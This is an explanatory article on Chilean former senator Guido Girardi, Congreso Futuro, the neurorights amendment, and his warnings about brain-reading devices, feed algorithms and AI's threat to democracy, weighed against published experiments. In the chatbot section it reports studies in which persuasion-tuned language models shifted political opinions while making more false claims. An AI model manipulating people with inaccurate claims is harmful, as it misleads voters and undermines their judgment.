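# Guido Girardi's warnings about AI, algorithms and manipulation of the mind

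## Who Guido Girardi is and where his warnings come from

Guido Girardi Lavín (born 1961) is a Chilean physician and former senator who argues that new technology can read and steer the human mind. He founded Congreso Futuro, a large annual forum on science and the future, and led the campaign that put protection for brain activity into Chile's constitution in 2021. His warnings cover devices that record or alter brain activity, software that picks what people see on social media, and artificial intelligence in general. He believes all of these threaten free will, personal identity and democracy, and he wants binding rules to contain them.

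Girardi studied medicine at the University of Chile. He has directed the health and environment service of the Santiago region, according to the conference biography *Guido Girardi*. He entered the Chamber of Deputies in 1994, then represented western Santiago in the Senate for the centre-left Party for Democracy from March 2006 to March 2022. He was president of the Senate from March 2011 to March 2012.

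Several of his laws dealt with health, including one that requires food companies to print black octagons on products high in sugar, saturated fat, salt or calories. The same biography lists both food labelling and the neurorights reform among Chilean measures that other countries have adopted. In both cases Girardi, a doctor as well as a legislator, treated a commercial product as a hazard to its users and asked the state to set limits on the seller.

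### Congreso Futuro and the Senate

Congreso Futuro began in December 2011, during Girardi's year as Senate president, as part of the bicentenary of Chile's National Congress. He organised the first edition with Patricio Melero, a deputy of the conservative Independent Democratic Union, so the forum had sponsors on both sides of Chilean politics. Scientists, philosophers and Nobel laureates give public talks over several days. Entry is free, and people can also follow online.

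The forum has grown steadily. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Autoridades y expositores compartieron las primicias de Congreso Futuro 2024* (2024) reported that the January 2024 edition had 105 speakers, 70 of them from abroad. The latest edition drew more than 65,000 people in person and 120 experts, three of them Nobel laureates, according to Marca Chile's *Congreso Futuro democratizes knowledge and serves as a barometer of the future* (2026), an interview with Girardi by the body that promotes the country's image abroad. Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro 2027 tendrá más de 130 expositores* (2026) reported that the organisers expect more than 130 speakers at the next edition, from 11 to 16 January 2027 at the Estación Mapocho cultural centre in Santiago, with further events in the regional capitals.

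That edition's motto is "The challenge of being human", and its programme is close to Girardi's own concerns, with three "summits" on philosophy, on geopolitics and democracy, and on the future of work. The listed guests include Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who writes on the ethics of AI; Josep Borrell, the European Union's former foreign policy chief; and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu (Puranoticia, *Congreso Futuro 2027 debutará en Estación Mapocho con récord de expositores*, 2026). There is also a youth edition for people aged 15 to 29. *Congreso Jóvenes Futuro apuesta por desconectar para volver a pensar* (Corvalán, 2026) describes its aim as getting them to stop consuming digital content automatically and return to face-to-face conversation.

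Girardi told Marca Chile that no other parliament brings together all of its country's universities, its academy of sciences, the private sector, the regions, mayors and young people. He said that the organisers had already taken the model to Bolivia, Spain and Morocco, and that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wants to make it exportable. In a speech to the forum on 17 January 2022, the Senate's leaders ranked it among the five most prominent such meetings in the world, but gave no measure (Senado de Chile, 2022). Because Girardi and the Senate's leaders were praising their own event, the attendance figures are more reliable evidence, and they show an unusually large audience for talks about science.

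The forum is linked to lawmaking through one Senate committee, the Comisión Desafíos del Futuro, Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación (the committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation). Girardi chaired it for part of his time as a senator. Mediabanco reported that, as chair, he travelled to London to sign a cooperation letter with the British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which advises legislators on scientific questions. The agreement covered exchanges of experience and joint work on reports about how science affects public policy. In the 2022 speech, the Senate's leaders thanked the committee's members by name, starting with Girardi. Two other members, Carolina Goic and Alfonso de Urresti, also signed the neurorights bills he introduced.

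The Senate remained involved in the forum after his departure. Ximena Rincón, who then chaired the committee, launched the 2024 edition with him. At the presentation of the 2027 edition, the Senate's president, Paulina Núñez, promised to turn the forum's discussions into policy and legislation, and named AI regulation, digital violence and strengthening democracy as matters for parliament. The committee's current chair, Rojo Edwards, said there that the central question was what it means to remain human as AI advances. The forum evidently has support well beyond people who share Girardi's politics, since Núñez and Edwards both belong to the political right, which he has accused of profiting from fear on social media.

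The Fundación Encuentros del Futuro, a private body, now runs Congreso Futuro with the Senate. It receives a presidential subsidy, which it must account for under a finance ministry order, *Aprueba convenio sobre rendición de cuentas de la subvención presidencial* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2025). Girardi is the foundation's executive vice president. Some outlets, including Puranoticia and CNN Chile in *La derecha está enganchando con la amígdala de la gente* (2026), call him its president, but executive vice president is the usual title and the one used in the Marca Chile interview and the conference biography.

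### Rafael Yuste's warning

Girardi told Marca Chile that the country's lead in neurorights, the proposed rights that would protect the mind and the data drawn from it, is "a direct result of Congreso Futuro". The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste took part in the forum and warned about devices then under development. In Girardi's retelling, these devices are expected to read emotions, feelings and even the unconscious, and reading the mind makes it possible to write on it. Girardi grants that the technology could also help against Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. He says he and his colleagues set out to create a new human right to preserve identity because of Yuste's warning.

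Yuste is a Spanish neurobiologist at Columbia University in New York. He was one of the scientists who proposed the BRAIN Initiative, a United States research programme that develops tools for recording and altering brain cell activity. Girardi calls him, somewhat inaccurately, the "global director of the Brain Project". In November 2017, Yuste and his co-authors argued in the journal *Nature* that neurotechnology and AI needed ethical rules on four matters: privacy and consent, agency and identity, the enhancement of human abilities, and bias. They had therefore published most of what became the list of neurorights before Yuste began working with Girardi.

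The chronology in the Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Chile* broadly supports Girardi's account. Yuste, who founded and chairs the foundation, spoke at Congreso Futuro in January 2018 and met Girardi in January 2019 to explore a constitutional amendment. The campaign presented its proposals to Congress on 7 October 2020. The Senate's future committee approved the amendment unanimously that December, and Chile's president signed it on 25 October 2021 as Law 21.383.

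Both versions come from leaders of the campaign, so neither is an independent check on the other, though they agree on the order of events. But "a direct result" leaves out a lot. A year passed between the talk and the meeting, and almost two more before the bills. The Neurorights Foundation also credits work with the science minister, the Catholic University and Kamanau, a Chilean foundation that promotes technology from a human rights perspective. It seems fairer to say that the forum brought Yuste to Chile and into contact with a senator who chaired the relevant committee.

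Yuste had his own reasons for wanting Chile to go first. In an interview with the newspaper La Tercera, excerpted in Fundación Futuro's *Rafael Yuste* (2021), he said that Chile could be a world pioneer in regulating neurotechnology and could bring the matter into the field of human rights. His larger goal was an addition to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. He spoke at Congreso Futuro again that year, by video link, while the bills were before parliament. By then the forum had become a place to win support for a law as well as to hear warnings. Yuste is still making the case, and in an August 2026 interview in La Prensa, *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología* (2026), he explained why the privacy of the mind needs a legal framework.

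### What the terms mean

Neurotechnology covers the devices and methods that record or change brain activity. Simple devices include consumer headsets that use electroencephalography, in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the faint voltages that large groups of nerve cells produce together. More complex devices include implants, which surgeons place inside the skull and which can record from far smaller groups of cells or stimulate them with current. A brain-computer interface turns such recordings into commands, for instance to move a cursor. *The Rise of Neurotechnology Calls for a Parallel Focus on Neurorights*, a Scientific American opinion article in favour of the Chilean bill, mentions rehabilitation after a stroke as one possible use. Although the article supports regulation, it calls the science "primitive at present" and criticises half-truths in the promotion of these devices.

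Brain data include both the recordings and whatever anyone infers from them. The inferences matter most for privacy. A string of voltages means little to a layperson, but a company may use it to estimate whether the wearer is tired, attentive or ill, and may get it wrong. According to Scientific American, games and health monitoring are likely to produce large amounts of such data, some of it erroneous, held by the firms that own the devices.

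Neurorights, as the Chilean proposal framed them, are five:

- personal identity, so that technology does not alter a person's sense of self
- free will, so that people make their own decisions without outside control through neurotechnology
- mental privacy, so that nobody collects or uses brain data without consent
- equitable access to technologies that augment human capacities
- protection against bias and discrimination, including bias in the algorithms that interpret brain data

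The list mixes different kinds of claims. Mental privacy resembles what personal data law already protects, and a court can picture what a breach would look like. Free will is much harder to define, let alone enforce. Equitable access would require the state to share out a benefit, while most of the others would require it to prevent a harm.

A recommendation algorithm chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, usually to hold their attention. It uses a record of what the person clicks, watches and skips to predict how likely they are to respond to each available post or video, and it puts the likeliest ones at the top. The person's reactions are then used in later predictions. Girardi told CNN Chile that the business model of social networks is "the capture of attention", and that their algorithms therefore amplify violent, extreme and threatening material.

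The software works from people's behaviour and has no direct contact with the brain, so a legal right over brain data does not obviously cover it, even if it influences people more than any headset on sale. Girardi often describes both technologies as forms of manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, whereas persuasion offers reasons the person can assess. Only evidence can show whether a headset or a feed manipulates anyone, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

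### Statements from 2019 to 2026

As a senator, Girardi could turn a warning into a bill, and the main entries from his Senate years are steps towards a law on neurotechnology. Since March 2022 he has no longer had a vote in the Senate and has spoken on behalf of a foundation, mostly about AI and social media.

- January 2019, as senator: he meets Yuste to discuss a constitutional amendment on the brain.
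- 7 October 2020, as senator: he and Yuste, with other specialists, present two neurorights bills in Congress. One would amend the constitution, and the other would set detailed rules.
- 2022, as general editor: he brings out the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Chile tiene Futuro desde sus Territorios* (2022), a 544-page book on the work of the Senate's future committee between 2018 and 2022.
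- August 2023, as a private claimant: he wins a Supreme Court ruling against Emotiv, an American maker of brain-recording headsets, over his own brain data.
- January 2024, as executive vice president of the foundation: at the launch of a Congreso Futuro centred on AI, he names climate change and AI as transformations without precedent that bring both critical risks and opportunities, as Radio Nuevo Mundo reported.
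- June 2026, for the foundation: on the CNN Chile programme *Influyentes* he describes the present as an age of "neuropopulism", his word for a politics that feeds on fear and falsehood in social media.
- 30 June 2026, as a columnist for the state broadcaster TVN: Girardi (2026), in *Recuperar la tecnología que nos hizo humanos*, warns that AI could displace human beings and leave institutions obsolete.
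- 10 August 2026, as founder of Congreso Futuro: he gives Marca Chile his account of Yuste's influence and speaks of a possible "post-human era".
- End of November 2026, for the foundation: at the presentation of Congreso Futuro 2027 he asks how institutions, education and democracies can adapt to change that outruns people's capacity to process it.
- 2 December 2026, as executive vice president: on Radio Infinita's *Mirada Infinita* (2026) he discusses the rapid advance of AI with the journalist Juan Manuel Astorga, and how it could radically transform society.

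Girardi's emphasis has changed, but he still discusses the earlier subject. After leaving the Senate, he joined a panel at the Universidad Autónoma de Chile on AI, the metaverse and neurorights, El Maule Informa reported. In the Marca Chile interview, he also moved from AI and the future of humanity to devices that read the brain.

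## Free will and identity: the argument that technology can read and rewrite the mind

Girardi made his argument about the mind most fully in 2020 and 2021, while the Senate was debating the constitutional amendment. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), the official record of the amendment's passage, reproduces the motion he signed with four other senators, his remarks in committee and two long speeches to the full chamber. He made the same case more briefly to Marca Chile in August 2026. It has four steps:

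- Neurotechnology can read, or soon will read, thoughts, emotions and even the unconscious.
- Anyone who can read a mind can also write on it, and so put into it beliefs, hatreds or memories that its owner never had.
- People whose minds someone else has written on lose their free will and identity, and they cannot notice the loss, because the brain cannot tell an inserted experience from a real one.
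- Legislators must therefore protect the mind before companies sell the devices widely.

Girardi has become more careful about the claim that technology can read the mind. On 16 December 2020 he told the Senate that neurotechnology could "already" read the unconscious, and that the means of inserting foreign thoughts existed too. In 2026 he said that the devices "promise" to read the mind and are still under development. The later claim is easier to defend, but it is a forecast.

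Girardi calls the danger "the last frontier". He was already using the phrase in committee in 2020, and in April 2021 he credited it to the Morningside Group, the scientists and ethicists Yuste had brought together. In his account, platforms such as Facebook and Google study people's data to predict and change what they do, while a neural device enters the brain itself.

The motion gives some reasons that Girardi mostly left out of his speeches. The senators argue that knowing more about any object brings more control over it, and they apply this to the brain. The general claim is doubtful, since astronomers know a great deal about stars but cannot control them. The senators also cite billions of dollars of public and private investment as a sign of where the research is heading. Their best reason is legal. Courts hold people responsible because they assume that people act of their own will.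 If a device could make someone act without their will being involved, the law would lose its basis for assigning responsibility, and a judge might have to decide whether a man with an implant chose to strike his neighbour or the implant caused him to do it.

### What the devices can read

Yuste told the senators in 2020 that no neurotechnology product then on sale worried him. He was concerned about work in progress, such as a Facebook project to turn thoughts into typed words, with a vocabulary of 100 words at first and 1,000 later. Facebook dropped its plans for a headset that would do this in 2021.

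Girardi went further than his adviser, telling the Senate that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had developed an interface that sends one person's thoughts to another. The motion he had signed two months earlier describes a much more limited device, a wireless implant that recorded a pig's neurons as the animal ran around its pen. Neuralink has since placed implants in people, who use them to move a cursor.

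Consumer headsets read far less from the brain than implants do. Amunátegui Perelló (2025) explains in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* that the skull lies between the electrodes and the brain, so the electrodes pick up only a poor signal of broad waves, which software then interprets. A headset can still show whether something has caught its wearer's interest, and firms already sell headbands for meditation and for monitoring the attention of pupils and workers.

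When a school makes a pupil wear a headband that records her attention, the device changes nothing in her brain. She loses some privacy, and she may feel pressure to look attentive if her teacher can see her score, but that pressure comes from the teacher. Girardi's own case against Emotiv was also about data rather than changes to the brain.

Laboratory equipment decodes brain activity more accurately than a headband. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy, Zhang and colleagues recorded the brain signals of 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised, and trained a model to reconstruct the text from those signals. The model got 32% of characters wrong on average with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and needs a large machine in a shielded room, and 67% wrong with electroencephalography, the method used in consumer headsets.

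Brain implants come closest to what Girardi fears. *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses* (Kunz and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. When they imagined saying sentences, a decoder identified the words from a vocabulary of 125,000 with up to 74% accuracy. It could also detect numbers while participants silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to say the numbers in their heads. The researchers also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user thought of a password, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

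This is a long way from the early decoder that Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* describes, which turned brain scans into "jumbled and agrammatical" text. Decoders can now read some private inner speech, at least in people with electrodes in their brains. But these decoders all work on words that a person is hearing, typing or saying inwardly, and none of them reads the unconscious. It is also hard to see how anyone would check a reading of the unconscious, since people do not know what their own contains, as Girardi himself told the Senate.

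### Whether reading opens the way to writing

Reading the brain and writing to it usually need different equipment. An ordinary recording headset only has sensors, and no software update will make it stimulate the brain. Writing also doesn't depend on reading. The motion mentions cochlear implants, which send signals into the auditory nerve of deaf people. Surgeons were fitting them decades before anyone could decode a sentence from the brain.

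In some cases, though, reading brain activity has made it possible to change it. About ten years ago, Yuste's team at Columbia used holographic lasers to alter the activity of neurons in a mouse, causing a visual hallucination through which the team could control its behaviour. Yuste told La Prensa that he feared someone might use these techniques to turn people into "puppets". He calls this his "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who warned about atomic energy.

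In experiments of this type, researchers first record which neurons respond to a real image and then activate the same ones, so reading comes before writing. They also have to modify the neurons genetically to respond to light, open a window in the skull and train the animal to react to the image. The result is a single false image and the reaction the animal was trained to give. Girardi's examples of writing to the mind are a changed religion, a new hatred and an invented life story, and nobody knows which neurons to activate to produce any of those.

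Some medical treatments already both read and alter patients' brain activity. Nita Farahany, a law professor who writes about brain privacy, described one case to 80,000 Hours. A woman whose depression had not responded to repeated treatments agreed to have electrodes implanted in her brain. Her doctors identified the firing patterns that accompanied her worst symptoms, and the implant now interrupts those patterns whenever they appear. Farahany compares it to a pacemaker. In February 2025 the United States regulator approved a similar system for Parkinson's disease, which senses brain signals and adjusts its stimulation in response.

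These implants do write to the brain, and they can change how a person feels by damping or boosting brain activity, but they do not insert thoughts. Girardi told the Senate in April 2021 that neurotechnology could give people with Alzheimer's disease back their memories and life history. No treatment does this. His hopes and his fears both assume that someone can compose a memory and install it.

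Reading the brain can also help companies influence people without acting on the brain directly. Farahany argued in Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain* that once people control their computers through brain sensors, companies will be able to use the data to understand them and to try to change their behaviour. A firm that knew from a headset which advert had excited a user could show more like it. This seems the most plausible way for reading to lead to "writing" in the near future, and it needs only a sensor and a screen. It is also much closer to what platforms already do than Girardi's "last frontier" suggests.

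### Free will, hidden influence and identity

In April 2021 Girardi warned that if people could use these devices without limits, human freedom would end, because a computer could take control of a brain. He moves between free will, autonomy and identity, but these are different, and a device may threaten one without affecting the others.

Philosophers who debate free will mostly ask whether anyone can choose freely if earlier causes fix every choice. Neurotechnology doesn't change the answer, because if determinism rules out free will, nobody had it before the technology arrived either. But many philosophers think people can be free even though their choices have causes, as long as the causes are of the right kind. On that view, a brain device matters a great deal because it might be the wrong kind of cause.

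Ennio Vivaldi, then rector of the University of Chile, told the committee that when a mother strokes her child's head, the child's brain releases chemicals much like tranquillisers. So influence on the brain is nothing new, and every conversation leaves some physical trace. Senator Carolina Goic took up the example in the Senate and said that the difference with neurotechnology was that someone else did it with an intention. But the mother has an intention too, so a better test of whether an influence is wrong is how it works, and whether the person could know about it and refuse.

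A doctor who explains the risks and benefits of an operation is persuading her patient. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Farahany's examples of manipulation were autoplay, which keeps people watching, and notifications sent in batches timed to bring them back. Users can still resist these techniques, which work best on people who aren't thinking about them. Direct brain stimulation bypasses perception and judgment, because the current changes the activity of neurons whatever the person thinks of it.

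The case of the woman with the implant suggests that stimulation is not the worst of the three, because consent and openness matter more to freedom from hidden influence than whether a device touches the brain. She was persuaded before she was stimulated, since she heard the reasons for the operation and accepted them, and she knows what the device does. If anything, she has more control over her life than she had when she was ill. Someone who secretly changed the settings would be manipulating her with the same electrodes.

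Consent does less to protect identity. María Teresa Muñoz, of the Universidad Católica del Maule, pointed out at one committee session that a person who consented could still have their integrity disturbed under the motion's wording. A patient may agree to treatment and afterwards find it hard to recognise herself. Yuste and his co-authors raised this problem in their 2017 *Nature* article, describing a man who had used a stimulator for depression for seven years. He had begun to wonder whether his behaviour with other people came from the device, his depression or himself.

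His case gives some support to Girardi's worry about identity, but it does not show that the patient had become another person. He remembered his earlier life and could ask the question. Depression also changes character, as does recovering from it without an implant. Such cases are weak evidence that stimulation destroys identity, though they seem a good reason to follow patients carefully after surgery and let them change their minds. Vivaldi told the committee that people with paralysis who had implants had so far suffered very few unwanted effects.

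In committee in 2021, Girardi himself wondered aloud whether human beings could be programmed to release dopamine, a chemical linked to reward, in response to altruism instead of competition and status, and so produce "a better humanity". That would mean rewriting minds on an enormous scale. He may have meant education or culture, since he had just been speaking of new ways to educate. But if programming people is wrong because it takes away their freedom, it is still wrong when done for a good purpose.

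### The "post-human era"

In the 2026 interview, Girardi said that "the very essence of humanity" was at stake because the world might enter a "post-human era", a term he used in an answer about AI and did not define. He asked for ethical decisions before people lose control of the future.

In committee remarks in 2020, Girardi said that Silicon Valley wanted to replace the human being with an "evolutionary continuer", a hybrid of human and machine. On his account, its thinkers see the brain as marvellous but too slow to compete with AI, so people will have to connect their brains to the cloud and keep updating themselves like a website. He called this outlook transhumanism and defined it as the belief that *Homo sapiens* is obsolete and needs improving.

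The philosopher Antonio Diéguez similarly told Telos (2025) that supporters of a union with machines expect the hybrid to count as a new species because of its abilities, such as an intelligence orders of magnitude above ours or a far longer life. Diéguez sees dangers in this, and says they are why many countries are promoting neurorights laws.

Nothing in the evidence on decoding and stimulation comes near such a hybrid. A decoder that gets up to 74% of imagined words right helps a paralysed person to speak, but it does not make anyone more intelligent. The warning also raises a different issue from mind control, because people might choose enhancement freely and knowingly, and protecting them from hidden influence would not stop them. Girardi saw this in 2020, when he said that if a company made a device that raised intelligence, everyone would end up wanting one. He also told the committee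 that technology had changed the species before, when fire and cooked food allowed the brain to grow. He would therefore need to explain why people should resist this change in particular.

### The case for acting early

A sceptic can agree that the mind deserves protection but still question why a parliament should legislate against machines that do not exist, since early rules can hold back research and new devices. Pedro Maldonado, who headed the neuroscience department at the University of Chile, welcomed the two neurorights bills but objected to a clause that would have made consent forms list a device's possible cognitive and emotional effects. He told the committee that nobody knew enough about the nervous system to write a complete list, and that the requirement would probably hold back new devices. Eduardo Hebel, rector of the Universidad de la Frontera, recalled that an earlier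 law on patients' rights had pushed clinical trials out of the country.

Girardi's reply is about timing. He told the Senate that parliaments are slow, and that Chile's law on digital television was out of date by the time legislators finished it. He thinks an industry becomes almost impossible to control once it exists, as with social media. The social scientist David Collingridge described the same dilemma in 1980. A technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to change by the time the harm is clear.

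The reply justifies some rules better than others. A duty to ask for consent before recording someone's brain activity would impose little burden, and it would be useful now because the headsets are already on sale. A ban on implanted life stories would apply to nothing that exists, and lawmakers would have to guess what the technology might look like. Girardi could base the case for early protection on attention headbands, inner-speech decoders and stimulators that change mood, all of which exist. He does not need the claim about the unconscious, which gives critics an easy reason to dismiss the rest of his argument.

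## Algorithms, AI and the survival of democracy

Girardi first used social media as an example of regulating too late. In his December 2020 speech on neurotechnology, he told the Senate it was already almost impossible to control how platforms captured information, used personal data and manipulated people. Yuste makes the same comparison. According to EUI's *Chile at the forefront of neurorights protection*, he believes it is too late to remedy the harm done by social media but not too late to protect the brain.

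Girardi still acted as though there was time. In committee that year, he said that he and his colleagues were also working on rules for platforms, and he described a danger he called "retroprogramming". He warned that as more of life moves online, the algorithms people write could begin to program people, producing emotions that the brain cannot tell from its own. This is the same argument he makes about writing to the mind with electrodes, applied to screens.

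The platform bill followed on 1 September 2021. In *Proyecto de ley que regula las plataformas digitales*, Girardi, Goic and colleagues (2021) wrote that self-regulation had failed and that platforms would probably protect their economic interests before their users' rights. They argued that platforms would censor certain ideas if that brought in the most money. Users become "one more product" as they hand over their data and accept standard contracts that they cannot change.

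Girardi's committee backed the bill, but the full Senate wanted more analysis before voting, according to Directorio Legislativo, which follows Latin American parliaments. The committee was discussing the bill again on 14 December. More than four years later, Derechos Digitales (2026), a digital rights organisation, still described Chile's platform rules as a patchwork with no overall strategy.

That delay fits Girardi's complaint about slow parliaments, but it doesn't show that this one couldn't keep up with technology, because some people thought the bill was bad. *Regulación de plataformas digitales en Chile*, a briefing from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, has a subtitle that translates as "good intentions, bad solutions".

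### The essay and its six risks

Girardi later extended the argument to democratic government as a whole in an essay called "¿Podrá la democracia sobrevivir a la inteligencia artificial?" ("Can democracy survive artificial intelligence?"), which the same foundation published in a collection. León Coronado, in *Los algoritmos que sueñan con la democracia*, a reply in that book, summarises it. He finds at least six risks in the essay:

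- Technology moves so fast that institutions become obsolete.
- There is a contest over the extraction of data.
- Algorithmic bubbles polarise people and fragment their thinking.
- AI systems take the place of human beings.
- Technology has deep effects on how the young think.
- Ultra-libertarian doctrines would replace democratic government with the rule of the market.

Girardi had been making the first of these arguments since 2020, when he told the Senate that AI was improving a hundredfold each year and would be improving a millionfold each year within five years. He did not say what he was measuring, so nobody can check either figure. He also contrasted nerve signals, which travel at 120 metres per second, with digital ones, which travel at the speed of light. But parliaments are slow because their members have to agree, and faster nerve signals would do little to change that. He was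 right about the general direction, because AI has advanced enormously since 2020 while Chile still has no overall strategy for platforms.

Girardi also said that AI would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence by 2045, a figure he attributed to Silicon Valley. A university official quoted by El Maule Informa traced it to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has for decades predicted that humans and machines will merge. This forecast by one enthusiast is a weak basis for a law.

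The risk of replacement could mean that AI takes people's jobs or that it takes over political decisions. León is thinking of politics when he mentions Romania, which named an AI system as an honorary government adviser in 2023, and Albania, which made one its anti-corruption minister in 2025. Elected politicians made both appointments and can reverse them. The greater danger seems to be that officials will follow a system's advice on benefits or policing because they no longer know how to question it. Girardi raised a similar worry in 2020, when he warned about people ceding decisions to "non-human entities".

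His claim about the young needs more evidence than he has offered. After he left the Senate, El Maule Informa quoted him as saying that AI was growing exponentially while "our capacities are diminishing". School test results have fallen in many countries over the past decade, but much of the fall came before chatbots. Phones, the pandemic and changes in teaching are all possible causes.

León, crediting Girardi, attributes the last risk to Donald Trump, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, who in his view promote extreme individualism and want to remove citizens' means of control. Thiel did write in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. The charge fits Trump poorly, though, because a president who wanted to hand government over to the market would be unlikely to impose high tariffs.

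### From attention to extreme content to more data

Girardi begins his account of how platforms damage democracy with the capture of attention. According to León Coronado's summary of the essay, platforms amplify extreme, violent or false posts because these provoke more interaction, which gives the companies more data. León adds that companies train AI on the same data, and so get better at predicting and directing what people do online.

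For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked about 800 American Twitter users to rate posts from their algorithmic feed and from a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Among the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. So the ranking does amplify anger, as Girardi says, although about half the political posts in the chronological feed were also angry.

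The evidence on falsehood is less favourable to him. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 United States election. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people who kept the algorithmic feed. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which gives some support to the idea of a bubble. Yet their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

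A more targeted experiment did find that reordering a feed changed how users felt about the other party. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts that were hostile to the other party or favoured undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others, and left the order unchanged for control groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

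A two-point change is small, but the researchers equate it to roughly three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. The experiment lasted only ten days, so it doesn't show whether such effects add up over years of use or fade as people get used to a new feed. It is still the best support for the mechanism Girardi describes, because the researchers changed only the order of the posts and feelings moved in both directions.

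X's own algorithm had a different effect. Gauthier and colleagues, in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions. They became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans care about. They did not come to dislike the other party more.

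Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had shown users conservative activists, and users had followed some of those accounts, which stayed in their feeds afterwards. This is a problem for the 2021 bill's proposal to let users of platforms that carry news choose a chronological order, because someone who switches after years on the algorithm still follows the accounts it led them to.

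Girardi usually speaks of bubbles and polarisation, but the X experiment suggests that a feed can also push its users in one political direction without making them angrier at each other. An owner who wanted to favour one party might prefer this effect because it would be harder to notice. The experiment does not show that anyone at X intended it. The results also come from American users of one platform and may not hold in Chile, which has more parties and a different media market.

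### Chatbots and true arguments

A chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections, whereas a feed can only rank what other people have posted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model that combined the most effective techniques shifted their ratings by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up to some of the conversations a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

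Opinions about candidates seem harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters less than two points towards him. But in Canada and Poland the shifts were closer to ten points.

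These are large effects for a single conversation, but the researchers paid people to have it. A campaign would first have to persuade voters who disagree with it to spend several minutes talking to its chatbot. Predictions about AI and elections have also been wrong before. Jackson and Woolley (2026) recall in *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* that experts expected 2024 to bring months of "AI elections". Nobody has shown that AI-generated content decided a national vote that year. This is only modestly reassuring, because the models have improved a great deal since.

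The way the chatbots persuaded people is a problem for Girardi's view of manipulation. Special training raised their persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring the message to the individual added little. The most useful instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. Lin and colleagues likewise found that chatbots persuaded far less when told to avoid facts. People were responding to what looked like reasons and knew they were in an argument, whereas Girardi fears influence that its target cannot detect.

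If a chatbot changes a voter's mind with true statements that she can check, it has persuaded her as a good pamphlet would, and it doesn't matter that a machine wrote them. But it manipulates her if she thinks it is neutral and it leaves out every fact on the other side because someone has paid for that. Each sentence may be true, but she has no reason to look for what is missing. If she had known who was paying, she could have listened as she would to a lawyer arguing for a client.

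In practice, the chatbots made false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of their claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Nobody can verify a long series of factual claims during a ten-minute chat. False claims presented as evidence exploit the listener's judgment, so some of this persuasion was manipulation, even if no one had programmed the models to lie.

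The small effect of tailoring also matters for the contest over data. León cites Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data in political campaigns, as proof that companies can profile people with "surgical precision" and manipulate their opinions. But Britain's data protection regulator, which finished its investigation in 2020, found that the firm had mostly used common techniques and that the firm's own staff had doubted their accuracy. There are good reasons to object to companies collecting personal data without permission, but in persuasion by chatbot, who trains and instructs the model seems to matter more than how much information it has about the voter.

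### León's objection

León accepts all six risks but thinks Girardi has the causes in the wrong order. He argues that the cause is concentrated private power, that slow institutions are a symptom, and that AI does not threaten democracy by itself. Even governments that try to adapt do so inside a digital system that companies designed for surveillance, control and profit. His main concern is who can shape that system for their own ends.

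León's argument is partly historical. After the Arab Spring of 2011, many people expected social media to weaken established powers. Two years later, Edward Snowden's disclosures showed how useful the same networks were for surveillance. Governments, companies and civil society tried to run the internet jointly through a United Nations forum, but this effort lost ground as the companies grew. The companies now control closed platforms and charge others for visibility on them, an arrangement León, following the economist Yanis Varoufakis, calls "technofeudalism". In the last stage, "technoauthoritarianism", the companies gain influence over the state. His main example is the alliance between Trump's second administration and parts of the technology industry.

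Girardi's list already includes much of this. The contest for data, the algorithmic bubbles and the ultra-libertarian doctrines all concern the power of private companies or their owners, and León attributes both the account of the business model and the charge against the technology leaders to Girardi. The 2021 bill also referred to the "asymmetric power" of those who run platforms. Whether faster institutions would help is still disputed.

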